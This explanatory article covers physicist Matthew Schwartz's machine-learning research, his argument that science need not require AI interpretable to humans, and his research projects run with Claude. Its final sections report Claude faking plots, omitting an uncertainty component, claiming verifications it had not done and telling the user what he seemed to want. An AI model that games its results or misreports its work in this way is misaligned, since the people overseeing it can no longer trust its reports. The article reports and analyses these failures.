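# Matthew D. Schwartz on artificial intelligence, physics and human understanding

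## Who is Matthew Schwartz, and how has he used machine learning in physics?

Matthew D. Schwartz is a theoretical particle physicist and professor at Harvard University. His field is quantum field theory, the mathematical framework that describes elementary particles and the forces between them. His textbook *Quantum Field Theory and the Standard Model* (2014) is standard in courses around the world, according to Harvard University's *Prof. Matthew Schwartz*. Outside his field he is better known for claiming that artificial intelligence will surpass human physicists and that science should not depend on humans understanding how it does so.

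Schwartz does part of his AI work with support from the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which the US National Science Foundation set up in 2020. Its physicists and AI researchers, from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts, use AI to do physics and ideas from physics to improve AI. Harvard University's profile, *Matthew D. Schwartz*, lists him as a founding member. In a 2026 account of his research for Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, Schwartz still describes himself as a principal investigator at IAIFI, meaning a scientist who leads funded research.

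### Quark jets and gluon jets

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together and knocks out quarks and gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Each turns into a narrow spray of other particles, called a jet, before it reaches the detector, so physicists have to work out from the jet which particle started it. Telling quark jets from gluon jets matters for finding new particles, since many of the expected signals contain mostly quark jets while the background consists mostly of gluon jets.

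The traditional method is to define observables, quantities that physicists compute from the collision data, such as the mass of a jet or the number of charged particles in it. A gluon should radiate roughly twice as much as a quark, so gluon jets tend to be wider and contain more particles. But quark and gluon jets overlap heavily in these quantities, and no single observable separates them well.

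A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the parameters to bring its outputs closer to the correct labels. Schwartz dates his first paper using modern methods of this kind to 2016. That paper, *Deep learning in color* (Komiske, Metodiev and Schwartz, 2016), tested whether a network given nearly raw data could outperform the observables physicists had designed. Schwartz had helped set the standard the network had to beat, through an earlier, thorough comparison of such observables with Jason Gallicchio.

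Other groups had already treated a jet as a greyscale picture, with brightness standing for energy. One example is *Jet-Images* by de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues (2015), whose co-author Ariel Schwartzman is a different physicist from Matthew Schwartz. Komiske, Metodiev and Schwartz laid a grid of 33 by 33 pixels over each jet and added colour. A pixel's red value was the transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam) of the charged particles that landed there. Green was the transverse momentum of the neutral particles, and blue was the number of charged particles.

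The network was convolutional, a type used to recognise photographs. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each patch matches them. Three layers of 64 filters fed a further layer, which produced a score for "quark" or "gluon". The team trained the network on 90,000 simulated jets of each kind for each energy range.

To compare methods, they set each one so that it accepted half of the quark jets and then counted the gluon jets that slipped through. They did this with two standard simulation programs, Pythia and Herwig. Lower numbers are better:

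| Gluon jets wrongly accepted (%) | Pythia, 200 GeV | Pythia, 1000 GeV | Herwig, 200 GeV | Herwig, 1000 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with colour | 4.6 | 3.4 | 16.5 | 18.6 |
| Network without colour | 4.8 | 4.0 | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Five observables combined | 5.2 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 21.0 |
| Charged-particle count alone | 7.4 | 5.7 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

In the best case, the colour network let through about a third fewer gluon jets than a decision tree that combined the five observables. At 200 GeV in Herwig, it did no better. The results depended far more on the simulator than on the method, and real collisions seemed to fall between the two programs, so the team advised against using the networks on real data yet. More encouragingly, a network trained on Pythia jets sorted Herwig jets about as well as one trained on Herwig jets, which suggests that it had learned physical differences rather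 than quirks of one program.

They also addressed the complaint that neural networks are black boxes. In one test, they gave the network a known observable as an extra input to see whether its score improved. Adding the number of pixels that hold 95% of a jet's momentum helped little or not at all, so the network had probably already extracted similar information. They admitted that they could not fully answer the complaint, but added, "Not understanding them does not mean the methods do not work." In his 2022 essay on interpretability, Schwartz develops that remark into a much larger argument.

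Physicists still use jet images. *Jet Image Tagging Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that converts jets into images so that networks built for image classification can process them.

### Cleaning up overlapping collisions

The LHC collides protons in bunches. Occasionally one pair hits head-on and produces something worth studying, while many other pairs in the same crossing collide softly and scatter low-energy debris, called pileup, over it. In *Pileup Mitigation with Machine Learning (PUMML)*, Komiske, Metodiev and colleagues (2017) put the average at about 20 extra collisions per crossing in the data up to then, and expected about 200 after the collider's planned upgrade. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) gives an average of more than 50 simultaneous collisions for the third run.

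Charged particles leave tracks that point back to the collision they came from, so software can discard most of the charged debris from other collisions. Neutral particles leave no tracks, so the 2017 team, which included Schwartz, used a network to estimate the neutral debris from the charged debris around it. The input was again a three-colour picture, with one colour each for the momentum of all neutral particles, of charged debris, and of charged particles from the main collision. The output was a picture showing only the neutral momentum from the main collision.

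This network had 4,711 parameters. For scale, PaLM, the Google language model that Schwartz discusses in his 2022 essay, had 540 billion.

On simulated jets with an average of 140 overlapping collisions, the correlation between measured and true jet mass was 65.5% with no cleaning. It rose to 97.4% with PUMML, compared with 94.0% for PUPPI and 91.3% for SoftKiller, two widely used methods based on hand-written rules. PUMML also reduced the typical spread of the errors in jet mass to 13.0%, less than half that of either other method. The methods differed less on a jet's total momentum, which is easier to recover, with correlations of 99.7% for PUMML, 98.0% for PUPPI and 99.4% for SoftKiller. The network also worked at pileup levels far from those in its training data.

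The team then looked inside a stripped-down version with a single filter. It had arrived at a simple rule:

neutral momentum from the main collision = total neutral momentum − β × charged pileup momentum

Here β is a constant. The rule has the same form as Linear Cleansing, a method that Schwartz and three colleagues had worked out by hand a few years before. In one test, the fitted β was 0.59, compared with 0.62 predicted from the physics. But the full network did better than this rule by using further correlations that the authors found hard to disentangle from its filters.

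All of this was in simulation, without a full model of the detector, and the 2025 review makes a more modest claim, that PUMML matched rule-based algorithms at removing neutral pileup. Other designs soon followed. *Pileup mitigation at the Large Hadron Collider with Graph Neural Networks* (2018) reports up to about 30% better resolution than PUPPI from a network that represents a collision as linked particles and needs no pixel grid.

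Schwartz's 2021 review, *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics*, argued that in about five years machine learning had begun to displace the field's older methods and change how physicists think about data. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), he cites the review for the example of the top quark, a heavy particle that decays almost at once. Physicists used to identify top quarks by looking for signs of another particle, the W boson, among the decay products. Neural networks trained on simulated decays do significantly better, without being told to look for the W boson.

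### From numbers to formulas

A jet classifier takes numbers as input and outputs a number, but theorists mostly want formulas. From 2022, Schwartz's group tried to get neural networks to work on formulas.

To predict how likely a particle process is, physicists add up contributions from the different ways it can happen. Many of these contributions are Feynman integrals, and solving one often yields polylogarithms, a family of functions that extends the ordinary logarithm. The simplest one after the logarithm itself is the dilogarithm, Li₂(x), which is the integral of −ln(1−t)/t from 0 to x. A calculation can produce up to about a thousand dilogarithm terms even when a short equivalent exists. The short form is neater, and it also helps because individual terms can blow up at points where the complete expression does not.

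Dersy, Schwartz and Zhang (2022), in *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning*, began with three identities. Leaving out ordinary logarithms and constants, which are easy to restore, they are:

- inversion: Li₂(x) = −Li₂(1/x)
- reflection: Li₂(x) = −Li₂(1−x)
- duplication: Li₂(x²) = 2 Li₂(x) + 2 Li₂(−x)

One of their test problems was to simplify

−4 Li₂(4/(x−4)²) + 8 Li₂(2/(x−4)) − 8 Li₂(2/(x−2))

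Duplication splits the first term into −8 Li₂(2/(x−4)) and −8 Li₂(2/(4−x)). The first of these cancels the middle term of the problem. Applying inversion, then reflection, then inversion again turns Li₂(2/(x−2)) into −Li₂(2/(4−x)), and everything else cancels, leaving zero.

Each step is easy once someone has pointed it out, but it is hard to know which identity to use and when, since a move such as duplication can make the expression longer before it gets shorter. Schwartz and his coauthors compare this to a sacrifice in chess. They therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and earns a reward whenever it reaches a new low in the number of terms. Their best version solved 89% of the problems that reduce to zero. A conventional search solved 91% but examined about twice as many expressions.

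Their other approach used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to translate long formulas into short ones. The team made 2.5 million training pairs by writing down simple expressions and scrambling them with the identities. On new problems, the transformer gave a correct answer 91% of the time, but it didn't show the steps.

They also tested the transformer on a harder task, turning a polylogarithm's symbol back into a function. The symbol is a kind of algebraic skeleton that is much easier to simplify than the polylogarithm itself. Physicists can reduce a polylogarithm to its symbol, but they have no general recipe for the reverse. For dilogarithms, the transformer's best guess was right 82% of the time and one of its top five guesses was right 91% of the time, compared with 59% for a conventional algorithm they wrote for comparison. For the next two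 levels of polylogarithm, where they had no conventional algorithm, one of the top five guesses was right 88% and 89% of the time.

In *Learning the Simplicity of Scattering Amplitudes*, Cheung, Dersy and Schwartz (2024) extended the method to scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability of a collision's outcome. The textbook calculation for a process involving five gluons gives hundreds of terms, but in the 1980s Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that their sum simplifies to a single term.

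The new transformers were trained on ten million scrambled pairs. With ten guesses per problem, they found a valid simpler form for 96% to 99% of new expressions, depending on the number of particles. But they did not generalize far beyond their training. A network trained on at most three scrambling steps solved only 46% of five-particle problems with five steps, even with 20 guesses.

To handle long expressions, Schwartz and his coauthors borrowed from the way people do algebra. A second network learned to pick out terms likely to combine, the transformer simplified each small group, and the program repeated the cycle until the expression stopped getting shorter. This method reduced 97% of five-gluon expressions with fewer than 50 terms to the single Parke–Taylor term, but fewer than half of those with more than 100 terms. Its most striking success was an amplitude for three scalar particles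 and two gravitons (the hypothetical carriers of gravity), which it reduced from 298 terms to two in about half an hour. Schwartz and his coauthors knew of no earlier appearance of the two-term formula in the literature.

A wrong guess does little harm in this kind of work, because the program puts numbers into the old and new formulas and discards the new one if the values differ. A physicist can therefore rely on the result without knowing how the network found it. Physicists can't check a jet classifier's answers this way on real data, because nobody knows for certain which particle started a given jet.

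### What agents changed

Schwartz and his co-authors trained separate transformers for four, five and six particles, and every new kind of problem required another large set of artificial examples. A large language model is a far more general network, trained on vast amounts of text, that can write prose, mathematics and code. An agent is a large language model that repeatedly issues commands, runs programs and reads the results. A physicist can now describe a calculation in words and have one system search the literature, do the algebra, write the simulation code and plot the output.

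Schwartz says the "real phase transition" came when he moved from chatting with models on the web to running Claude with access to his files and command line. He guided it through a full calculation in December 2025, and in 2026 he reported that he was doing all his research with language models, usually on four or five projects at once. Colleagues described similar changes at a Harvard panel that April. Pattison (2026), in *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, reports that the applied mathematician Michael Brenner's group uses coding agents to write many candidate programs for a problem, such as forecasting COVID-19 hospitalisations, then searches for the best performers. Pattison also notes that the systems still needed close expert supervision and had so far produced few insights beyond those of humans.

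Schwartz still writes some of his own code, and he has gone back to writing his own papers, because he enjoys it and it helps him think.

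## Does science need AI that humans can understand?

Schwartz published a two-page comment, *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, in *Nature Reviews Physics* in November 2022, three years before he guided Claude through a full calculation. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, define interpretability roughly as the degree to which people understand how a machine-learning system works. Schwartz argued that science can do without it, and that people will lose any hope of it as machines improve.

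### The argument of the 2022 essay

Schwartz says that even when an AI system makes correct, testable predictions, scientists tend to hesitate to trust it until someone can explain its success in simple terms. He calls this desire for a simple explanation instinctive and expects it to become increasingly hard to satisfy.

His main example is the top quark, which neural networks identify better than physicists' own methods do. To learn why, researchers inspect the network's internal numbers, fit a formula to its output, or compute Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Schwartz thinks this work reflects a hope that a few familiar observables, such as evidence for a W boson, could match the network if physicists combined them better. He considers this hope misguided because the network always does better than the observables people extract from it. He considers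 this extra performance "key to its power" and expects it to keep growing.

Schwartz then argues that symmetries matter because they make physics simpler for people. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same, such as rotating an entire experiment. He is answering the idea that a network that has learned a symmetry must understand the physics. Electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity. Good notation also helps people, for example Feynman diagrams, the sketches physicists use to organise calculations. A machine may need neither symmetries nor notation, and it may use more powerful concepts that no human could ever grasp. In a later talk, which Physics World covered, Schwartz pointed out that machines can visualise higher-dimensional spaces and hold far more in memory.

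Schwartz concludes that the demand for explanation reflects "anthropocentric bias", the habit of treating human minds as the standard for everything. He expects AI to displace human understanding from its central place, much as astronomy displaced the Earth from the centre of the Solar System. He supports this with a chart comparing the growth of neural networks with the evolution of brains.

Schwartz cites Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that if a lion could talk, we would not understand him, and Thomas Nagel, who argued that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat. He adds, "We should not be expected to teach calculus to a cat," and asks why machines should then be able to explain things to us. He is cheerful about the prospect and looks forward to reading AI-written papers on problems that people have long failed to solve, and to watching their quality "advance beyond my cognitive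 horizon".

Nagel's bat and Wittgenstein's lion support Schwartz's argument less than they seem to. Nagel was writing about experience, such as how echolocation feels to a bat. Biologists can't share that feeling, but they can explain how a bat uses echoes to find an insect. Wittgenstein's lion has a way of life very different from ours, whereas language models are trained on human writing. Schwartz's essay describes one, Google's Minerva, whose answers to science questions included explanations in words and equations.

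### Can a machine understand what it cannot teach?

Schwartz was partly answering an article in the same issue. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment. It would transform science, but they think scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. They put AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in the same category.

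Their definition of understanding comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. If a computer found the best battery material yet, that would be a discovery, but chemists would gain understanding only if they could use the underlying principle elsewhere without the computer.

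Krenn and his coauthors propose that a machine has shown understanding if it can either recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or pass its understanding on to a human expert. They also describe a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher understands the theory. They believe that a machine with real understanding should always be able to pass it on, even if it goes far beyond current human knowledge.

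Insisting on teaching makes sense because scientists can't look inside a colleague's mind either, so they judge the colleague's understanding by what he or she can explain. Without some such test, the only evidence would be correct predictions, which an oracle could make without any understanding.

Schwartz compares their view to a saying often attributed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. He replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales. Success at teaching children is therefore little evidence that teaching would work across a much wider gap.

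This is a fair answer to the strongest version of their claim. Even if teaching a human is enough to prove understanding, a machine that fails to teach may still understand. Krenn and his coauthors assert that it doesn't, but they don't argue for this separately. The definition they borrow is even compatible with Schwartz's case, because it makes intelligibility depend on who the scientists are and what they already know. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) raises the reverse possibility, that a machine might bring people new understanding without having any itself.

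But Schwartz doesn't show that the gap is too wide to cross. Unlike cats, people can use notation, computers and centuries of teaching to extend what they can grasp. Schwartz himself calls good notation "of incalculable value".

### When the data change

A sharper reply came from within IAIFI, the institute Schwartz belongs to. Anna Golubeva (2022) objected that he had considered what AI might achieve in physics but ignored how people already use it. She first wrote the piece, *On interpretability in AI*, for the institute's internal chat.

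Golubeva's example is a program for classifying X-ray images. Its developers trained it on images from one laboratory, where it worked well, but it did poorly on images from another. Researchers ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a system or its input to see what changes, and found that the program relied largely on the markers that laboratories put at the edges of their images. Even after a correction, its performance varied with the imaging device, the resolution, and the patients' age and ethnicity. Golubeva argues that without interpretability, scientists can either use AI only where they can check it against known answers, which is too restrictive for science, or use it without knowing when it will fail, which she finds unacceptable.

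Schwartz's own research supports her only in part. His team couldn't say how well its 2016 jet classifier would do on real collisions. But switching the simulator used for training made little difference, so the network apparently did not rely on anything like a laboratory marker. The team learned this by testing the network, without having to read its internals. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, recommends this approach in general, testing and certifying a model's behaviour instead of trying to open the black box. The weakness is that people tend to test for the failures they have thought of.

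Golubeva leaves out a further choice. Scientists can sometimes check an answer that nobody knew beforehand, as Schwartz's group did with its simplified formulas.

Golubeva also rejects the comparison with cats and lions, because people build AI systems for their own purposes and can build in the ability to explain. The Next Web (2020) had reported a related argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She wants developers to build models that are interpretable from the start, because explanations that a second model supplies afterwards are often unreliable.

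However, engineers can build an AI system without understanding it, because they write the training procedure but training sets the parameters. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a *New York Times* article that recommends treating AI "more like a natural phenomenon than a human invention". This comparison weakens Golubeva's argument from design, but it does little to support Schwartz, since physicists have managed to understand many natural phenomena.

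### How much of a jet network can physicists read?

Physicists can test Schwartz's claim about the gap directly by extracting observables from a network, training a simple classifier on those observables alone, and measuring how much worse it performs than the network.

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, did this for W bosons two years before the essay. They had a convolutional network that slightly outperformed a combination of six standard observables. They gathered pairs of jets, one from a W boson and one ordinary, that the network and the six observables ranked in opposite orders. Then they searched 7,545 candidate observables for the one that most often agreed with the network on those pairs. The winner was

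Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

The sum runs over all choices of four cells in the jet image. Each z is a cell's share of the jet's transverse momentum, and each θ is the angular distance between two cells. Squaring the shares gives more weight to energetic particles, and the square root makes the observable more sensitive to small angles. Physicists had overlooked this observable until then.

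The network had a 95.31% chance of ranking a random W jet above a random ordinary one. The six observables reached 95.04%, and adding the seventh raised this to 95.28%, which matches the network within the uncertainty. But the seven observables and the network still ranked about 3% of pairs differently, as had the six. The formula is also much harder to read than "the mass of the jet", though a physicist can say what it measures.

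Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, improved on the method. For W bosons, their classifier matched the network after they added eight observables and then outperformed it, so the network doesn't always do better. They also tested top quarks, Schwartz's own example, starting with the jet's mass, its transverse momentum and the mass of its most likely W boson, then adding nine observables from a list of more than 7,000. The table shows roughly how many ordinary jets each classifier rejects for every one it wrongly accepts, when set to keep 30% of the top quarks, so higher numbers are better.

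| Classifier | Parameters | Ordinary jets rejected per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nine selected observables plus three basic ones | 1,440 | 1,249 |
| ParticleNet-Lite | 26,000 | 1,262 |
| Particle Transformer | 2.14 million | 1,602 |
| ParticleNet | 366,000 | 1,615 |
| LorentzNet | 224,000 | 2,195 |
| PELICAN | 45,000 | 2,289 |

Twelve observables match ParticleNet-Lite, but the best network makes little more than half as many mistakes as they do. So Schwartz was right that a substantial gap remained for top quarks. Das and his coauthors leave open whether their method selected the wrong observables or physicists have yet to invent the missing ones. *Reweighting and Analysing Event Generator Systematics by Neural Networks on High-Level Features* (2025) reports that a model using physicists' observables performed about as well as Particle Transformer, when both models could use only the detail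 that the detector's hadronic calorimeter, which measures particle energies, can resolve.

The two best networks in the table are relevant to what Schwartz says about symmetry, because their designers built in Lorentz symmetry, the principle from relativity that the laws of physics are the same for observers moving at different constant speeds. PELICAN beats Particle Transformer with about a fiftieth of the parameters. Symmetry evidently helps machines as well as people, at least with the amounts of data and computing power in these studies, though a much larger network might not need it.

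His prediction that the gap "will only increase with time" can't hold forever on a fixed task such as identifying jets from top quarks, because statistics limits how well any classifier can do. The best possible classifier computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a given jet if it came from a top quark divided by the probability if it did not. Physicists disagree about how close existing classifiers come to this limit. *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024) used artificial jets with known probabilities and found that the best classifiers fell well short. *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) used a different generator of artificial jets and found them within a factor of two of the limit. *The fundamental limit of jet tagging* (2026) extends the comparison beyond top quarks. The gap could still grow across science as a whole if machines keep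 taking on harder problems.

More recent work examines the inside of a network directly. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small Particle Transformer, with about 1.3 million parameters, trained to recognise top quarks. The network appears to have reduced the task of finding three clusters of energy to the easier one of finding the two that come from a W boson. It seems to have rediscovered the search for the W boson, which Schwartz had used in his essay to illustrate the traditional human approach, in contrast to the machine's "qualitatively different" one.

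### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Extracting an observable doesn't show that people can learn a machine's more unusual ideas. The best evidence on whether they can comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Twelve days after Schwartz's essay appeared, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) reported in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* many close matches between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations, although it had never seen a human game.

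In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans lacked. In her reply to Schwartz, Golubeva had recommended coauthor Been Kim's research on communication between people and machines.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The team compared its internal activations along the line it preferred with those along worse lines. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, and required that

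v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and worse lines. They looked for the simplest v that met this condition. They kept a concept only if it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero to learn, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. This supports Schwartz less than it seems to, because the candidates included familiar concepts and ones that applied to a single position, and the filter tested whether another machine could learn them.

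Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles. In one position most players would press an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that turns out to be the only way to keep its advantage. An earlier version of the study, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the scores:

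| Grandmaster | Correct before study (%) | Correct after study (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

All four improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group. One grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involved valuing space and active pieces above winning back lost material. The study is still evidence against the idea that a superhuman machine's concepts must be beyond human understanding. It doesn't show that people can learn everything that makes AlphaZero strong, and Schwartz could fairly say that the grandmasters learned the part that was teachable.

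People can understand some of language models' results more easily, because the models write in human notation. Anthropic (2026) describes how physicists calculated amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand and gave the unwieldy expressions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The model simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. Physicists can read, check and use the formula, even if they don't know what happened inside the network when it found the pattern.

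### Insight, reliability and oversight

People want interpretability for different reasons, and Schwartz's argument works better against some of those reasons than others. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* opens with the questions of whether you can trust a model, whether it will work in deployment, and what else it can tell you about the world.

Schwartz mainly addresses the last of these, scientific insight. He and Krenn disagree partly about what science is for, which no experiment on jets will settle. An oracle could satisfy someone who mainly wants correct predictions and useful technology, but not someone who thinks understanding is an essential aim of science.

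Schwartz says much less about reliability. He mentions scientists' distrust at the start, but discusses the case where the AI's predictions are already "testably correct", while Golubeva worries about cases where they aren't. His later experience somewhat supports her concern. In 2025 he caught Claude adjusting parameters to make plots agree, and decided he had to check every step himself. He could do so because the calculation was in a language he knew. If the paper had been beyond his ability to understand, he would have had to rely on indirect tests.

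Oversight means being able to tell what an AI system is doing and to stop or correct it. The essay doesn't discuss oversight, which is hardly an issue for a program that sorts jets. Golubeva noted in 2022 that the models of the time were not "goal-seeking agents", but scientists now give agents tasks to pursue and access to their computers. Pattison reports that at the Harvard panel in April 2026, the astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner, on leave to work at Anthropic, suggested that people will continue to steer AI systems even if they don't fully comprehend them. That may be possible, but a good record of predictions isn't enough to show it. A hospital or an army is accountable for acting on an answer nobody understands, unlike a physicist who is content to admire it.

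Schwartz now describes the essay's argument more mildly than he made it. In 2022 he warned that any hope of understanding AI would "exponentially fade" and that some machine concepts might never be understandable to humans. In *Vibe physics*, in 2026, he summarised the argument as the claim that transferring understanding between biological and artificial intelligence "would become a fundamental challenge". Krenn and Golubeva could agree with that. But Schwartz doesn't seem to have abandoned the stronger view. At the April panel, the moderator, Christopher Stubbs, wondered whether an AI might one day announce that it understood quantum gravity but that humans weren't smart enough to follow the explanation. Schwartz said he thought that would happen "sooner rather than later".

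## What happened when Schwartz had Claude do research?

Schwartz has run two large projects with Claude. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he guided it through one particle physics calculation, supervising it as he would a graduate student and checking everything it wrote. In the summer of 2026, he let it look for problems that suited it, and they built a toolkit of programs to do the calculations. He has also used a language model to re-examine thousands of economics papers.

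### A second-year student's problem

In Schwartz's department, first-year theory students mostly take classes. Second-year students get a well-defined project that is almost certain to work, often a follow-up to an earlier paper. More advanced students choose their own directions. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz explains that he picked a second-year problem because he was confident he could do it himself and check every step. If Claude failed at that, it would certainly fail at anything more open-ended.

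The problem concerned collisions between electrons and positrons, which can produce a quark, an antiquark and a gluon. Physicists describe the shape of the debris with a single number, the C-parameter:

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

The λs are three non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the particles' momentum divides among three perpendicular directions. With two back-to-back jets, all the momentum is along one line, so C = 0. If the particles fly out evenly in every direction, C = 1. If they all lie in one plane, one λ is zero and C = 3λ₁λ₂, which can't exceed 3/4.

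Three particles always lie in a plane, because their momenta must add up to zero. In the simplest calculation, which has only three particles, C therefore can't exceed 3/4, and the predicted distribution is still well above zero there before it drops to nothing. The next approximation adds a fourth particle, which can leave the plane and push C higher. But it also adds a term proportional to ln²(C − 3/4), which grows without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. Physicists call this feature a Sudakov shoulder. The spike is an artefact of the approximation. Resummation replaces it with a smooth slope by adding up the largest logarithms from all the further approximations.

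Schwartz and two colleagues had already developed a method for such shoulders and applied it to two other measures of shape. The paper he produced with Claude, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), extends that method to the C-parameter. Schwartz acknowledges that experiments have less data near this shoulder than near the one for heavy jet mass, where resummation has already improved a measurement of the strength of the strong force.

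### Text prompts only

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they failed. He then decided to coach Claude through it using only text prompts, without editing its files or pasting in his own calculations. His rules let him paste in calculations by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini if those also came from text prompts alone.

All three models drafted plans and merged the best ideas. Claude then divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It saved a summary of each task in a file so it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them in a long conversation. The first pass took about two and a half hours. Claude still needed watching, as when it declared the first stage finished after doing 7 of its 14 tasks.

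After three days Claude had a 20-page draft. The whole project took 110 drafts, 270 sessions and about 36 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising.

### What Claude got wrong

The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted plots instead of fixing the errors behind them. One plot needed a band showing the uncertainty from three parts of the calculation. Claude decided that one part made the band too wide, so it left that part out and then smoothed the curve. The corrected plot looks much like the faked one, so a reader could not have caught the problem by eye.

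Claude also said it had verified things when it hadn't. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler, known approximations, it produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. It tended to stop checking after finding one error. If he pressed it long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want. He wrote standing instructions against using phrases such as "for consistency" to skip steps, but such instructions helped only a little.

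The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, which splits the calculation into one function for the initial collision, one for each jet, and one for low-energy radiation. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first. Confirming it took him hours, but Claude corrected it after a short prompt, which said that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. The new function measures only momentum perpendicular to the plane of the three jets, which makes sense because a collision can exceed C = 3/4 only if some of its particles leave that plane.

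So Claude could do the derivation but did not recognise that the paper needed it. A user who knew less physics would probably have kept the wrong formula.

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. They caught many errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Claude then used that solution. But in a few places all three models missed the same terms. None of them correctly applied MS-bar, a standard convention for removing infinities, and they couldn't sort out a leftover log(4π). Models trained on similar textbooks can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a result is correct than it seems.

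Schwartz also used tests that a wrong formula is likely to fail, such as checking that the prediction does not depend on an arbitrary scale introduced in the calculation. Claude did each test in about five minutes, compared with perhaps two weeks for a student who did not know how, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to run.

Despite all this, the January 2026 paper still has at least one step that isn't rigorous. To show that three particles can't exceed C = 3/4, it writes C as a fraction and then maximises only the numerator, although the denominator also varies. The limit is correct, as the argument about the plane shows, but this step doesn't prove it.

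Schwartz writes that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". People concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have used his account as an example of misaligned behaviour. That label fits, since Claude produced work that looked right instead of the work he had asked for. It is harder to tell whether Claude hoped to deceive him, because a model that had only learned that smooth, consistent plots win approval could behave the same way.

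### Was it ten times faster?

Schwartz estimates that the paper, which took two weeks with Claude, would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. He concludes that Claude accelerated his research tenfold. His estimate for working without AI implies a factor of about 6.5 to 11, so "tenfold" is near the top of his range. Pattison says Schwartz would have needed about four months alone, which makes the factor eight or nine.

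The project went 26 to 52 times faster in calendar time than it would have with a student, but it didn't save Schwartz nearly that much of his own time. An adviser who meets a student for an hour a week spends about 50 hours a year, roughly what Schwartz spent supervising Claude. The project also didn't train a physicist, and he acknowledges that students learn largely through the kind of routine work he gave to Claude.

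Nobody repeated the calculation without Claude, so the comparison depends on Schwartz's estimates from one successful project, which he had chosen because he knew how to do it. He says that most of his attempts at more ambitious problems with language models since then have failed, and an average speed-up would have to include the time spent on those. Bernstein (2026), in *AI*, calls the result a solid publication and urges readers to "drop everything" and read Schwartz's account, but estimates a threefold gain in his own work.

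The paper still has scientific value. It contains a new factorization theorem, the formula Claude first got wrong. Schwartz says that other physicists are using it and that a follow-up project will compare its predictions with data. He wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules forbade it because a language model can't take responsibility for a paper. The title page credits Claude as "AI research assistant", and Schwartz accepts full responsibility for the contents.

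### Problems that suit Claude

In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes a second project in which he let Claude find problems instead of pushing it through ones he had picked. The aim was to find "Claude-shaped" problems, the ones best suited to current language models. Many Claude-shaped problems involve applying a method from one field to a question from another. Few people know both fields well, but a language model has been trained on text about both.

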